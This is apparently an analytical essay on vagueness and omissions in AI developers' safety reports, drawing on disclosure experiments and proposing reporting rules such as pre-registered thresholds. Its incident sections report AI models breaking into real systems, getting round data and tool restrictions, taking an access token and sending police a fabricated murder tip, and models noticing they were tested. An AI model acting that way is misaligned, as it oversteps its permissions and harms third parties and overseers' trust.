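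How much outsiders doubt that a developer has results varies a lot between tests. Nobody would believe that OpenAI had no results from the tests its own framework relies on, so Dye's model doesn't explain silence about those tests well. Smith similarly objects to applying the model to earnings forecasts, since a firm must know something about its own earnings. He thinks it fits drug trials better, because investors can't predict when their results will arrive. Developers' private and exploratory tests are more like drug trials. If a company tries a new test of weapons planning and drops it after an alarming score, outsiders may never know that the test took place.

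Neither model explains why firms volunteer bad news. Smith cites research finding that managers issue pessimistic forecasts more often than standard disclosure models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for openness. OpenAI also volunteered bad news when it announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, although a strong cybersecurity result can also attract customers.

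### Readers who give silence too much credit

Both explanations so far assume that readers draw the right conclusions from a developer's silence. If enough readers think a silent developer is about average, a developer with a poor result can gain by withholding it, even when publishing is free and everyone knows the result exists.

#### Silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game much like the five-grade example. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave a sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. The 324 subjects in the main sessions at Harvard Business School were mostly undergraduates.

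In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it. Senders reported more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s and about 80 percent of the 3s, but only 44.5 percent of the 2s and 11 percent of the 1s. Unraveling was therefore mostly complete, but senders usually withheld bad results.

When receivers got no feedback, they guessed about 2.25 for hidden numbers that actually averaged between 1.7 and 1.8. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to do better by hiding it. When Jin and colleagues asked senders what they thought receivers guessed, their answers were close to the actual guesses on average.

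Several things that might have made receivers more sceptical had little effect. Receivers who also played as senders still guessed too high. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not significantly reduce receivers' losses, though only 57 receivers took part in that test. Subjects saw a summary of how often senders in their session had reported each number, but their guesses did not improve.

Telling receivers the true number after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds with this feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure should work better for qualities that buyers discover quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, than for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is even harder for readers to discover. They may wait years to learn whether a reassuring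 report was right, and they might never find out.

#### True but vague ranges

Senders in that experiment had to be exact or silent. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied what happens when they can also be vague. In their Munich laboratory, 158 subjects played 15 rounds with secret numbers from 0 to 5. About half the subjects played a flexible version, in which a sender could name any range that contained the true number. The others played a precise version, in which a sender had to give the exact number or say nothing.

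Senders in the flexible version quickly learned to send a range from their true number up to 5. Those with a 3 most often sent 3 to 5, and those with a 4 sent 4 to 5. Senders with a 2 mostly stayed silent in the early rounds but later favoured 2 to 5. A sceptical reader who sees "2 to 5" should guess 2, by the same reasoning as for the box of apples. A naive reader takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5. The researchers classified 43 percent of the readers as naive.

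Requiring precision prevented senders from reporting flattering ranges, but it also made them less willing to disclose anything. They sent a message 75 percent of the time in the flexible version and 51.5 percent of the time in the precise one. Silence also misleads naive readers, so it wasn't clear in advance that precision would help them.

Precise language reduced naive readers' average error by about 0.25 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Sophisticated readers did slightly worse with it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. For all readers together, the error fell by only 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant.

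Deversi and colleagues attribute this to a few senders who mistakenly hid the best possible number, nearly all of them in the precise version. When they kept only the senders who followed the most profitable strategy, the overall reduction was 0.16 points and statistically significant. They chose this restriction after seeing the results, so this result is weaker evidence than the main comparison. However, the remaining senders may behave more like a company with lawyers and a communications team.

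A rule against vague wording in system cards could have the same side effect. A developer that now reports a score of "no higher than 80 percent" might instead publish nothing about the test. Deversi and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory disclosure with precise language wherever a mandate is practical. Where it isn't, they still see a case for requiring precision in voluntary disclosures. A regulator may be unable to tell whether a silent firm has a result, as in Dye's model, but it can easily see when a published result is vague. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main product tester, already requires companies that advertise a rating of "very good" to give the exact mark as well.

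The experiment is a limited guide to safety reports because its senders knew the exact number. A developer may be vague because its tests are inconclusive, and forcing that developer to give a single figure would make readers too confident.

#### Words in place of numbers

It is clear which values a range such as "2 to 5" includes, unlike most of the wording that critics of system cards complain about. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, studied when people switch from numbers to ordinary words. Senders in the experiment could lie, so it falls between cheap talk and hard evidence.

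In the first of two studies, 500 online participants told 500 others how likely they were to draw a red ball from a box. Each sender wrote one message with a number and another with a word such as "probable", then chose which to send. When senders earned more for accurate predictions, they chose the message with a word 14 percent of the time. When they earned more for pushing the prediction up or down, that share was 25 percentage points higher.

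Senders who chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide responded in much the same way. According to an earlier draft by Thaler and colleagues, they chose the range 22 percent of the time when their interests matched the reader's and more than half the time when they wanted to persuade. Since these ranges had clear endpoints, imprecision itself seems to be part of the appeal. Many people are reluctant to say something plainly false, and imprecision lets them exaggerate without doing so.

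The second study is more relevant to AI policy. In it, 145 academic researchers, most in tenure-track posts, described the results of real policy experiments to 66 policymakers. Researchers with an incentive to be accurate chose words over numbers 13 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those with an incentive to make the effect seem large. The second group's numbers were 13 percent larger than the first group's, while their words corresponded to effects 49 percent larger. They also used "considerable" and "substantial" much more often.

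Policymakers predicted effects 22 percent larger when their researcher wanted to persuade them. Some evidence suggested that words influenced them more than numbers did, but the sample was too small to be sure.

This could explain why a developer would write "no significant acceleration" instead of "less than double", which the basic cheap-talk model doesn't explain. The vaguer phrase is easier to defend if someone later produces an awkward figure. Thaler and colleagues caution that they did not measure how often researchers face such incentives in practice, and their study doesn't show how often AI developers act on them either. In a briefing on the study, the University of Warwick suggests pairing words with numerical benchmarks.

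### How well the subjects stand in for regulators and investors

The students who acted as receivers in these experiments, guessing a number for a few dollars, are an imperfect substitute for a regulator with a technical staff. Unlike them, a regulator can ask the developer what it left out, consult other evaluators and take weeks to read the report.

Still, professional experience may not be enough. The policymakers in the second study were mostly central government civil servants, and three-quarters had taken part in decisions about adopting policies, yet their views moved in the direction the researchers wanted. They were probably friendlier to research than most officials. They knew that some researchers had an incentive to exaggerate, but not whether theirs did, whereas a regulator reading a system card at least knows that the developer wants to sell the model.

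In the online study, half the receivers knew which way their sender wanted to push them. They adjusted for this slightly, if at all, when they received a number, and showed no sign of adjusting when they received a word. When senders wanted to persuade, receivers' predictions were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points after numbers and 26.1 after words. This is worrying for public communication because it suggests that a disclaimer about the developer's interests would do little by itself.

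Investors may be harder to fool than these subjects. Jin and colleagues describe older experiments in which buyers bid at auction for an asset whose seller could disclose its quality. Disclosure in those experiments came much closer to full unraveling. Competition for shares might have a similar effect, although the auctions could have introduced other biases. Ordinary customers seem more like the students. Film studios sometimes withhold weak films from critics before release, and Jin and colleagues cite evidence that audiences don't fully allow for this.

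The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about customers and the general public, and weaker evidence about professional investors. Regulators probably fall in between. They have more expertise than the students in the experiments, but they read only a few of these reports a year and rarely learn the truth afterwards. Feedback of that kind made the students more sceptical.

### Uninformed readers and misled readers

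In the cheap-talk model, vague disclosures leave readers uninformed but don't mislead them, because readers correctly discount a phrase like "low risk". The remedy is to make disclosures credible through outside checks or a binding commitment.

The sender in Jin and colleagues' game could have proved its number at no cost, and receivers would have believed it. Many receivers were misled because they overestimated the numbers that senders withheld. The remedy is to require the missing result or to explain to readers what its absence probably means. Explanation looks like the weaker remedy, since showing subjects how senders had behaved did not improve their guesses. A requirement also helps sceptical readers when a developer stays silent because disclosure is costly or because readers can't be sure a result exists. In the second case, though, someone must be able to find out that the developer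 ran the test.

The cheap-talk and withholding explanations also predict opposite patterns in what developers publish. Under cheap talk, alarming messages are more precise than reassuring ones, which fits OpenAI's verdict on Astra's cyberattack abilities. A developer that withholds checkable evidence will be exact about good results and vague or silent about bad ones. Google's omission of expert scores from its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more like withholding.

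## Other causes of vague reports, and how to tell the causes apart

A developer can also write a vague report without meaning to mislead anyone. It may not know how dangerous its model is, or it may have good reasons to keep some details private. Its staff may run out of time or not know what colleagues on another team have found.

### When nobody knows how to measure the risk

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), by Cotra of METR, makes a good case that the science is to blame for vague reports about the risk of people losing control of AI systems. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Even forecasts for the next few months are uncertain, because AI could suddenly speed up its own development.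 Cotra considers developers' claims about this risk too imprecise to verify or disprove.

A developer in this position can't honestly replace "low risk" with "0.3 percent". It may even distrust the results it has. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios, such as ones where it could attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its behaviour was poor evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

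However, Anthropic could have published those figures with the same warning. Uncertainty about what a result means is a reason to explain the result, but only sometimes a reason to omit it. Developers can also quantify some kinds of uncertainty. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval is 74 to 89 percent. Cotra thinks companies should publish far more of their evidence, even though the science is immature, so that outside scientists can form their own views.

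Vagueness about something easy to count, such as the number of simulated networks Claude Opus 4 broke into, is evidence against this explanation.

Honest doubt also shouldn't consistently favour the developer. Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was releasing Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, although it had not determined that the model needed them. A developer that wanted to exploit the uncertainty would have waited for proof before applying them.

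### Dangerous details and spoiled tests

Anthropic had a fair security reason to keep most of its questions about biological weapons private, and that reason applies equally to a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards. Withholding only a few questions does not protect a test, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar questions and train on those. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI evaluators, therefore suggests withholding a large proportion of the questions.

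The guidance also lists what evaluators can publish instead, such as how they built and validated the test, a general description of its contents and possibly invented examples. They can share more sensitive material with governments or oversight bodies. The risk of revealing dangerous information therefore can't explain omissions such as missing confidence intervals.

This explanation would also be less plausible if a trusted reviewer read the hidden text and found nothing dangerous in it. Anthropic does something like this for its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, showing the redacted passages to technical staff and some external reviewers and asking them whether the redactions are appropriate.

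### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to say little about the models they use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a company's research strategy. Disclosing a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. But Charnock and colleagues think summaries, short delays and confidential reports to auditors or regulators would deal with most of these concerns.

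Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for why Google wrote of Gemini 4 that there was no "significant" acceleration of AI research. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and this told competitors very little about how the staff used the model. Google could have given a similar figure.

One concern that Charnock and colleagues discuss is that a developer may attract criticism or regulators' attention if it admits that its models work with little human oversight. Summaries can limit the public embarrassment, but a regulator that learns the facts may still be alarmed. This conflict of interest is the same as in the cheap-talk model and has little to do with competitors. If a developer refuses to tell a regulator in confidence what it withholds from the public, fear of competitors is probably not the main reason.

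### Haste and the size of the organisation

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

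The July report was incomplete because Anthropic had hurried, and later work filled the gap. Similarly, OpenAI replaced its early hedge about Astra's cyberattack abilities with a firm verdict within weeks. Haste is a less convincing explanation when the same gap appears in report after report. For example, Anthropic has released several models without specifying what result would put one above its higher biology threshold.

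Large projects also leave gaps because nobody sees the whole. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the tests were connected to the internet because Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of problem "structural secrecy" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. When work is highly specialised, no single team sees how the organisation's small departures from the rules add up. A system card that draws on the work of many teams could easily be incomplete for the same reason.

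People can't choose to leave out a bad result they don't know about, so if disorganisation makes reports vague, developers should overlook good results about as often as bad ones.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for such a pattern in developers' safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, seven of which had more than one version, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what triggers a commitment, who must act or how strong the obligation is.

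Developers usually publish their own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no accounts, so its four pairs drop out of this part of the analysis. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

| Type of change | Number | Not fully identified in the developer's account | Share |
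|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 252 | 64% |

The 64 percent comes from a strict count, which includes changes where the account mentioned the general kind of commitment affected but not the details. These make up just over half of the 64 percent. A more lenient count, which includes only changes the account did not point to at all, gives 30 percent.

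Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version dropped that figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Readers of the Gemini 4 report could have compared the word "significant" with that figure. OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog didn't mention the change.

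When Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy, it often publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked. Zhu checked in full one revision that had a redline. The redline showed all five material changes, but the accompanying prose failed to fully identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision failed to fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

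#### Why the direction matters

Weakenings were 18 percentage points more likely than strengthenings to go without a full announcement. If changelog writers had just lost track of the changes, they should have omitted both kinds about equally often. The difference ran in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, although in some it was tiny. If omissions favoured neither kind of change, seven or more pairs would show more omitted weakenings only about 4 percent of the time.

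Still, more than half of developers' strengthenings lacked a full announcement, even though these changes made the developers look better. At the same rate, about 97 of the 187 weakenings would have lacked one, instead of 130. The asymmetry therefore amounts to about 33 of the 252 cases. Disorganisation, or a habit of writing short summaries, could account for most of the other cases without a full announcement.

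Developers did not fully announce 74 percent of removals. Zhu thinks the asymmetry between how they announce additions and removals fits an idea from organisational sociology called decoupling, in which the rules an organisation displays to outsiders diverge from what it does. Such an organisation would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. This doesn't require deliberate concealment, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. Editing could also contribute, because a team that shortens a policy deletes many small commitments and may honestly describe the result as "simplified" without listing them.

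Cheap talk doesn't explain these omissions well, since anyone with both versions can compare them. The omissions can mislead only readers who rely on the developer's account, so they are closer to withholding information from people who aren't suspicious enough when a developer leaves something out.

#### Limits of the study

Zhu designed the coding rules, knew the hypothesis and was the only human coder. Claude models did much of the first coding and all of the reliability checks. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, and agreement on a sample of 50 items was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The overall rates differed less. On that sample, two other Claude models put the strict share at 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58.

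The study also excluded system cards, so it doesn't show whether a company that is quiet about weakening a policy is also quiet about bad test results. The two may differ if lawyers and policy staff write the policies and researchers write the system cards. The study didn't compare AI with other industries either, so we don't know whether 64 percent is unusually high.

### Exact reports of bad news

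Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts in detail. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes actions by Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool.

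Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts some of the cases. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

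Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked it to. The report was still specific about what the models did, and a company that hides checkable bad news whenever it can would not have published it.

#### Would someone else have found out?

A developer gains little by hiding something that is about to come out anyway. That could explain why Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had already published its own report in August.

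This explanation is weaker for the false murder tip. Fortune reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the model had left the name and contact fields empty. Without Anthropic's notice, the police would probably never have connected the tip with Claude. Anthropic noticed the tip only on 28 September, more than two months after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay when they learned of the tip.

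Other developments had made outsiders more likely to discover the cases. Anthropic had been preparing transcripts for METR since August and had seen that this could turn up an incident its own search had missed. Once it told the White House and the affected agencies, someone was likely to make the cases public. Anthropic may have preferred to publish first, but that doesn't explain why it told the police about a tip they had never noticed.

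In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test conducted by Irregular, an evaluation company whose tests had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, but Google did not confirm its own until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

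Irregular knew about the incidents at both companies, so the risk of discovery was probably similar. Severity may explain part of the difference between their disclosures. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that no damage had occurred, that the behaviour was not misalignment, and that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Anthropic may also have valued a reputation for candour more than Google did. The likelihood of discovery therefore seems to explain these disclosures only in part.

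Incidents are also easier to describe exactly than risks. Anthropic could state what Claude had typed into a form, but it has no comparable fact to report about how close Mythos is to replacing a weapons specialist, so its openness about incidents is only weak evidence about its biology assessments.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations with what developers have published. "Contradicted" means the explanation can't account for the case by itself. Many of the judgments rest on one or two examples. The table includes disorganisation because Zhu's study is directly relevant to it.

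| Explanation | What should be vague or missing | Does it favour the developer? | What should change when checking improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Verdicts that nobody can check, but not public scores. *Supported* | Reassuring verdicts should be broader than alarming ones. *Supported by GPT-6 Astra, contradicted by GPT-6.1 Astra* | Verdicts should become more precise. *Untested* |
| Withholding | Results that readers don't know about or won't miss. *Supported* | Good results should be exact and bad ones missing. *Supported by Google's missing expert scores, contradicted by Anthropic's October report* | More bad results should come out. *Supported by Google's confirmation in September* |
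| Scientific uncertainty | Things that are hard to measure, but not simple counts. *Supported for biology verdicts, contradicted for Opus 4's network tests* | No. *Untested for test results* | Very little, until the tests themselves improve. *Untested* |
| Hazard | Test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws. *Supported, but contradicted by missing confidence intervals* | Often, because worse results are more useful to attackers. *Untested* | Trusted reviewers should see more, but the public report should stay much the same. *Untested* |
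| Haste | Results that arrive just before publication. *Supported* | No. *Untested* | Very little, but gaps should close with time. *Supported for Astra's cyber verdict, contradicted for biology thresholds* |
| Disorganisation | Findings spread across teams or companies. *Supported* | No. *Contradicted by Zhu's study, for policies* | Gaps should close when someone collects the evidence in one place. *Supported by Anthropic's fourth incident* |

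Cheap talk and scientific uncertainty could both produce vague biology verdicts, so finding more of them won't help much in telling the two apart. The predictions about checking are more useful for that, but they are mostly untested.

An experiment could test these explanations. Suppose several developers agreed to give an outside evaluator all their test results before writing their next system cards. For each result, the evaluator would record whether it was good or bad news, how uncertain it was and when the test had finished. A separate panel of security specialists would judge whether publishing the result would be dangerous. The evaluator would then choose half the results at random and tell the developer that it would check the card's account of them and publish its findings three months later. It would have to promise to keep the other half confidential, or the developer would expect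 a check on everything.

After the cards were published, readers who had not seen the results would try to infer each result from the text. If their guesses were far apart or far from the truth, the text was uninformative. If cheap talk is the cause, the developer should state its conclusions more clearly for results it expected the evaluator to check. If the developer is withholding results, the prospect of a check should mainly lead it to report more of the bad ones. If scientific uncertainty is the cause, the prospect of a check should make little difference, and the vaguest passages should be about the most uncertain results. If hazard is the cause, the missing details should mostly be ones the panel considered dangerous. If haste is the cause, the card should be vague about the tests that finished last, and a revised card two months later should remove much of that vagueness.

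The study would need about 100 results in each half to reliably detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of results that readers could work out. It would need more if results from the same card tend to be similar. Developers might put more effort into the passages they expected the evaluator to check and neglect the others, which would exaggerate the effect. The companies most willing to take part would probably be those with the least to hide.

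## Reporting formats that make claims checkable

A reporting format can make more of a system card checkable, for instance by giving a score and a threshold with each verdict. It can also show readers which results exist, so they notice when one is missing. But formats rarely change who picks the test, and a developer that picks its own can publish everything about it and still win approval for some dangerous models.

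### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. McCaslin's team consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability |
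| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active, and how hard testers tried to get round them |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, with confidence intervals and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many experts took the test, and how much time they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether staff disagreed about it |

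Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

The information has to be in the model report itself. If a developer's report leaves out experts' scores, the developer gets no credit, even if the test's creators published those scores in a separate paper. This rule would have helped readers of Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, who had to find the expert scores elsewhere.

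STREAM lets a developer leave out dangerous details if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. Readers then know what is missing and that someone else has looked at it.

STREAM therefore makes individual tests much easier to scrutinise. But it applies only to the tests a developer chooses to report, and it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could get full marks for a badly flawed test if the report gave readers enough information to spot the flaws.

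### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public platform that combines test results from many sources. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

Of the results, 96.5 percent also lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In the 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. The collection covers benchmarks of many kinds, so these figures are only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

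Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and compiled a longer checklist, parts of which go beyond STREAM. It covers whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, how the developer handles the "file drawer" problem (publishing good results and withholding bad ones), and any departures from the original test plan. These items matter because they concern tests that readers might otherwise never hear about.

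The platform can't collect most of this information because it relies on what developers and others have already published. It has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that testers file in advance, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Stating thresholds before testing

Four rules drawn largely from these formats would deal with most of the vagueness in current system cards. First, a developer should state, before testing, which results would change its verdict. Developers only partly do this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' updated safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

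A threshold can be useful without settling the question by itself. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the developer uses a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. The developer registers that a score below 60 percent, which is what science undergraduates score, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score on such an easy test would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and would lead to more tests.

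When a verdict rests on several kinds of evidence, the developer can register a rule for combining them. Another STREAM example has five conditions, including a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success and a majority of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards. The developer raises the risk level if at least three are met. Anthropic's verdicts on its higher biology threshold, CB-2, depend heavily on expert judgment, so a rule like this would suit them. The verdicts would still involve judgment, but the rule would fix in advance how much the experts' opinions count.

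The developer can still change its mind if it learns something unexpected, but STREAM requires it to acknowledge the change. Without a registered threshold, a developer whose model scores 71 percent can announce that the limit was 75, and nobody can tell whether it would have chosen 75 after a score of 78.

If a test plan contains dangerous details, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it, one of the options in Ghosh and colleagues' checklist. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word produces a different string, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. After the tests, an evaluator could read the plan, recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer had not changed it. A dishonest developer might publish hashes of several plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient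 plan. To prevent this, developers should have to number their hashes and show the evaluator every plan.

### Listing every evaluation

The second rule is that a developer should list all its relevant evaluations, including those whose results it doesn't publish. In Dye's model, developers can stay silent because outsiders don't know which results exist, and a full list would remove that doubt.

Developers test their models constantly during training, so a list of every run would be too long to be of much use. A workable rule might require developers to list every test of a dangerous capability on any version they considered releasing, including abandoned tests and versions they later shelved. They would list each test before starting it, then add the result or their reason for withholding it.

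The list could be dangerous if it showed attackers which methods most worry the developer. Publishing only general descriptions and code numbers would reduce this risk, and an independent party could hold the full version.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of whatever tests a developer has run, without prescribing benchmarks or requiring a full set, so that small companies and open-source projects can use it. That is reasonable for a small project, but a company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford to keep a full list of its tests.

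Someone still has to check that the list is complete, which readers can't do from the list alone.

### Giving scores with their context

The third rule requires each score to come with a comparison, a measure of uncertainty and an account of how the model's performance was elicited. These details matter because scores for the same model can vary: three organisations reported GPT-5 scores between 84.7 and 98.9 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Ghosh and colleagues think differences in the testing setup are the likely reason.

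A developer should describe the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the time limits and the effort its testers put in. It should also report how the score changes under other conditions. In an invented example in STREAM, a model scores 47.3 percent with the standard setup and 63.7 percent with extra software, more generous limits and the best of five attempts. The second figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve.

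Comparisons between a model and human experts need similar detail. Experts who are rushed or have no reason to try hard will do badly, which will make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer recruits only the world's leading specialists, a dangerous model may look harmless beside them. STREAM therefore lists the experts' qualifications, recruitment, time limits and incentives among the details to report.

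### Itemising changes to commitments

The fourth rule is that a developer should list every material change to its safety framework. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions often don't identify these changes. A marked-up copy helps, but readers still have to work out which of the many edits matter.

Each entry in the list could give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. If the developer moved a commitment to another document, the entry should include its new location. Most usefully, the developer could also state whether the latest model would have received a different verdict under the old version. Readers would then learn whether a change in wording had any practical effect, and this should take little extra work because the developer already has the results.

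### A vague verdict rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this verdict: "The model shows moderate ability in virology but does not significantly increase risk, and it remains below our threshold. We have also streamlined our safety framework." The table shows what the developer might have to write instead under the four rules. All the details are invented.

| Rule | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Thresholds stated first | "On 3 March, before testing, we registered two thresholds. A score below 50% on our virology test would rule out expert-level skill, and a higher score would require a trial with novices. The model would cross our risk threshold if it raised novices' success rate by 25 percentage points or more." |
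| List of evaluations | "We ran seven evaluations and report five. We abandoned one because of a grading error and withheld one because its contents are hazardous. A government institute has seen both results." |
| Scores in context | "The model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 69). Twenty virologists averaged 54% (48 to 60). Our testers spent 120 hours on prompts and tools, using a version of the model that does not refuse. In the trial, 12 of 30 novices completed the task with the model and 8 of 30 with only the internet, a difference of 13 points (−10 to 37)." |
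| Changes to commitments | "In January we raised the threshold for the trial from 10 points to 25. This model would have crossed the old threshold." |

Both versions describe the same model, and the developer's verdict is technically correct in both. But a reader of the second version learns that the model scored higher than the average virologist, and that it is below the threshold only because the developer raised the threshold two months before registering its test plan.

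Readers can also see from these numbers that the trial was too small to rule out an effect above the threshold of 25 points. The best estimate of the model's effect is 13 points, but the interval runs up to 37. With the same success rates, the developer would have needed about 125 people in each group instead of 30 to rule out an effect that large. The registered threshold should also have specified whether the best estimate or the top of the interval had to be below 25. If it had to be the top of the interval, the developer could not have concluded that its model was below the threshold.

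Numbers like these can give a false sense of precision. The interval of 55 to 69 percent reflects only the limited number of questions, not the risk that the questions were poor stand-ins for the work of making a weapon, which may be a much larger source of error. A developer should describe that problem in words, as one of STREAM's examples does by noting that about 30 percent of a test's questions cover techniques an attacker probably wouldn't use. It should also be free to call a result inconclusive, because a developer that must give a single figure may report nothing, as some senders did in Deversi and colleagues' experiment.

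### Labels, numbers or both

Whether a developer should publish a label such as "low risk", a number or both may depend on how far its interests differ from its readers'. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models a sender that has a private standard, such as an auditor's risk score. The sender can report a different number, but it loses more the further that number is from the standard. For an AI developer, the standard might be its safety team's risk score. The developer could publish a lower figure, but it would have trouble defending a large gap to its staff or in court.

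In one version of Bertomeu's model, readers learn less from a report when the developer faces a larger penalty for departing from its internal score. Suppose that danger levels and errors in the internal score each have a variance of 1. By Bertomeu's formula, the variance that remains after readers see the report is 0.28 when the penalty is 1, 0.44 when it is 4, and 0.50 when the developer can never depart from the score.

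This happens because Bertomeu's sender knows both the score and the true danger level. When the score is wrong, the sender moves its report partly towards the truth. It also shifts the report in its own favour, but readers know its bias and can allow for it. A very strict rule prevents both the self-serving shift and the useful correction. Real developers don't know the exact danger level and readers don't know the exact bias, so this is a weak argument for letting companies adjust their scores. It is a better argument for checking that an internal score is accurate before tying public reports to it.

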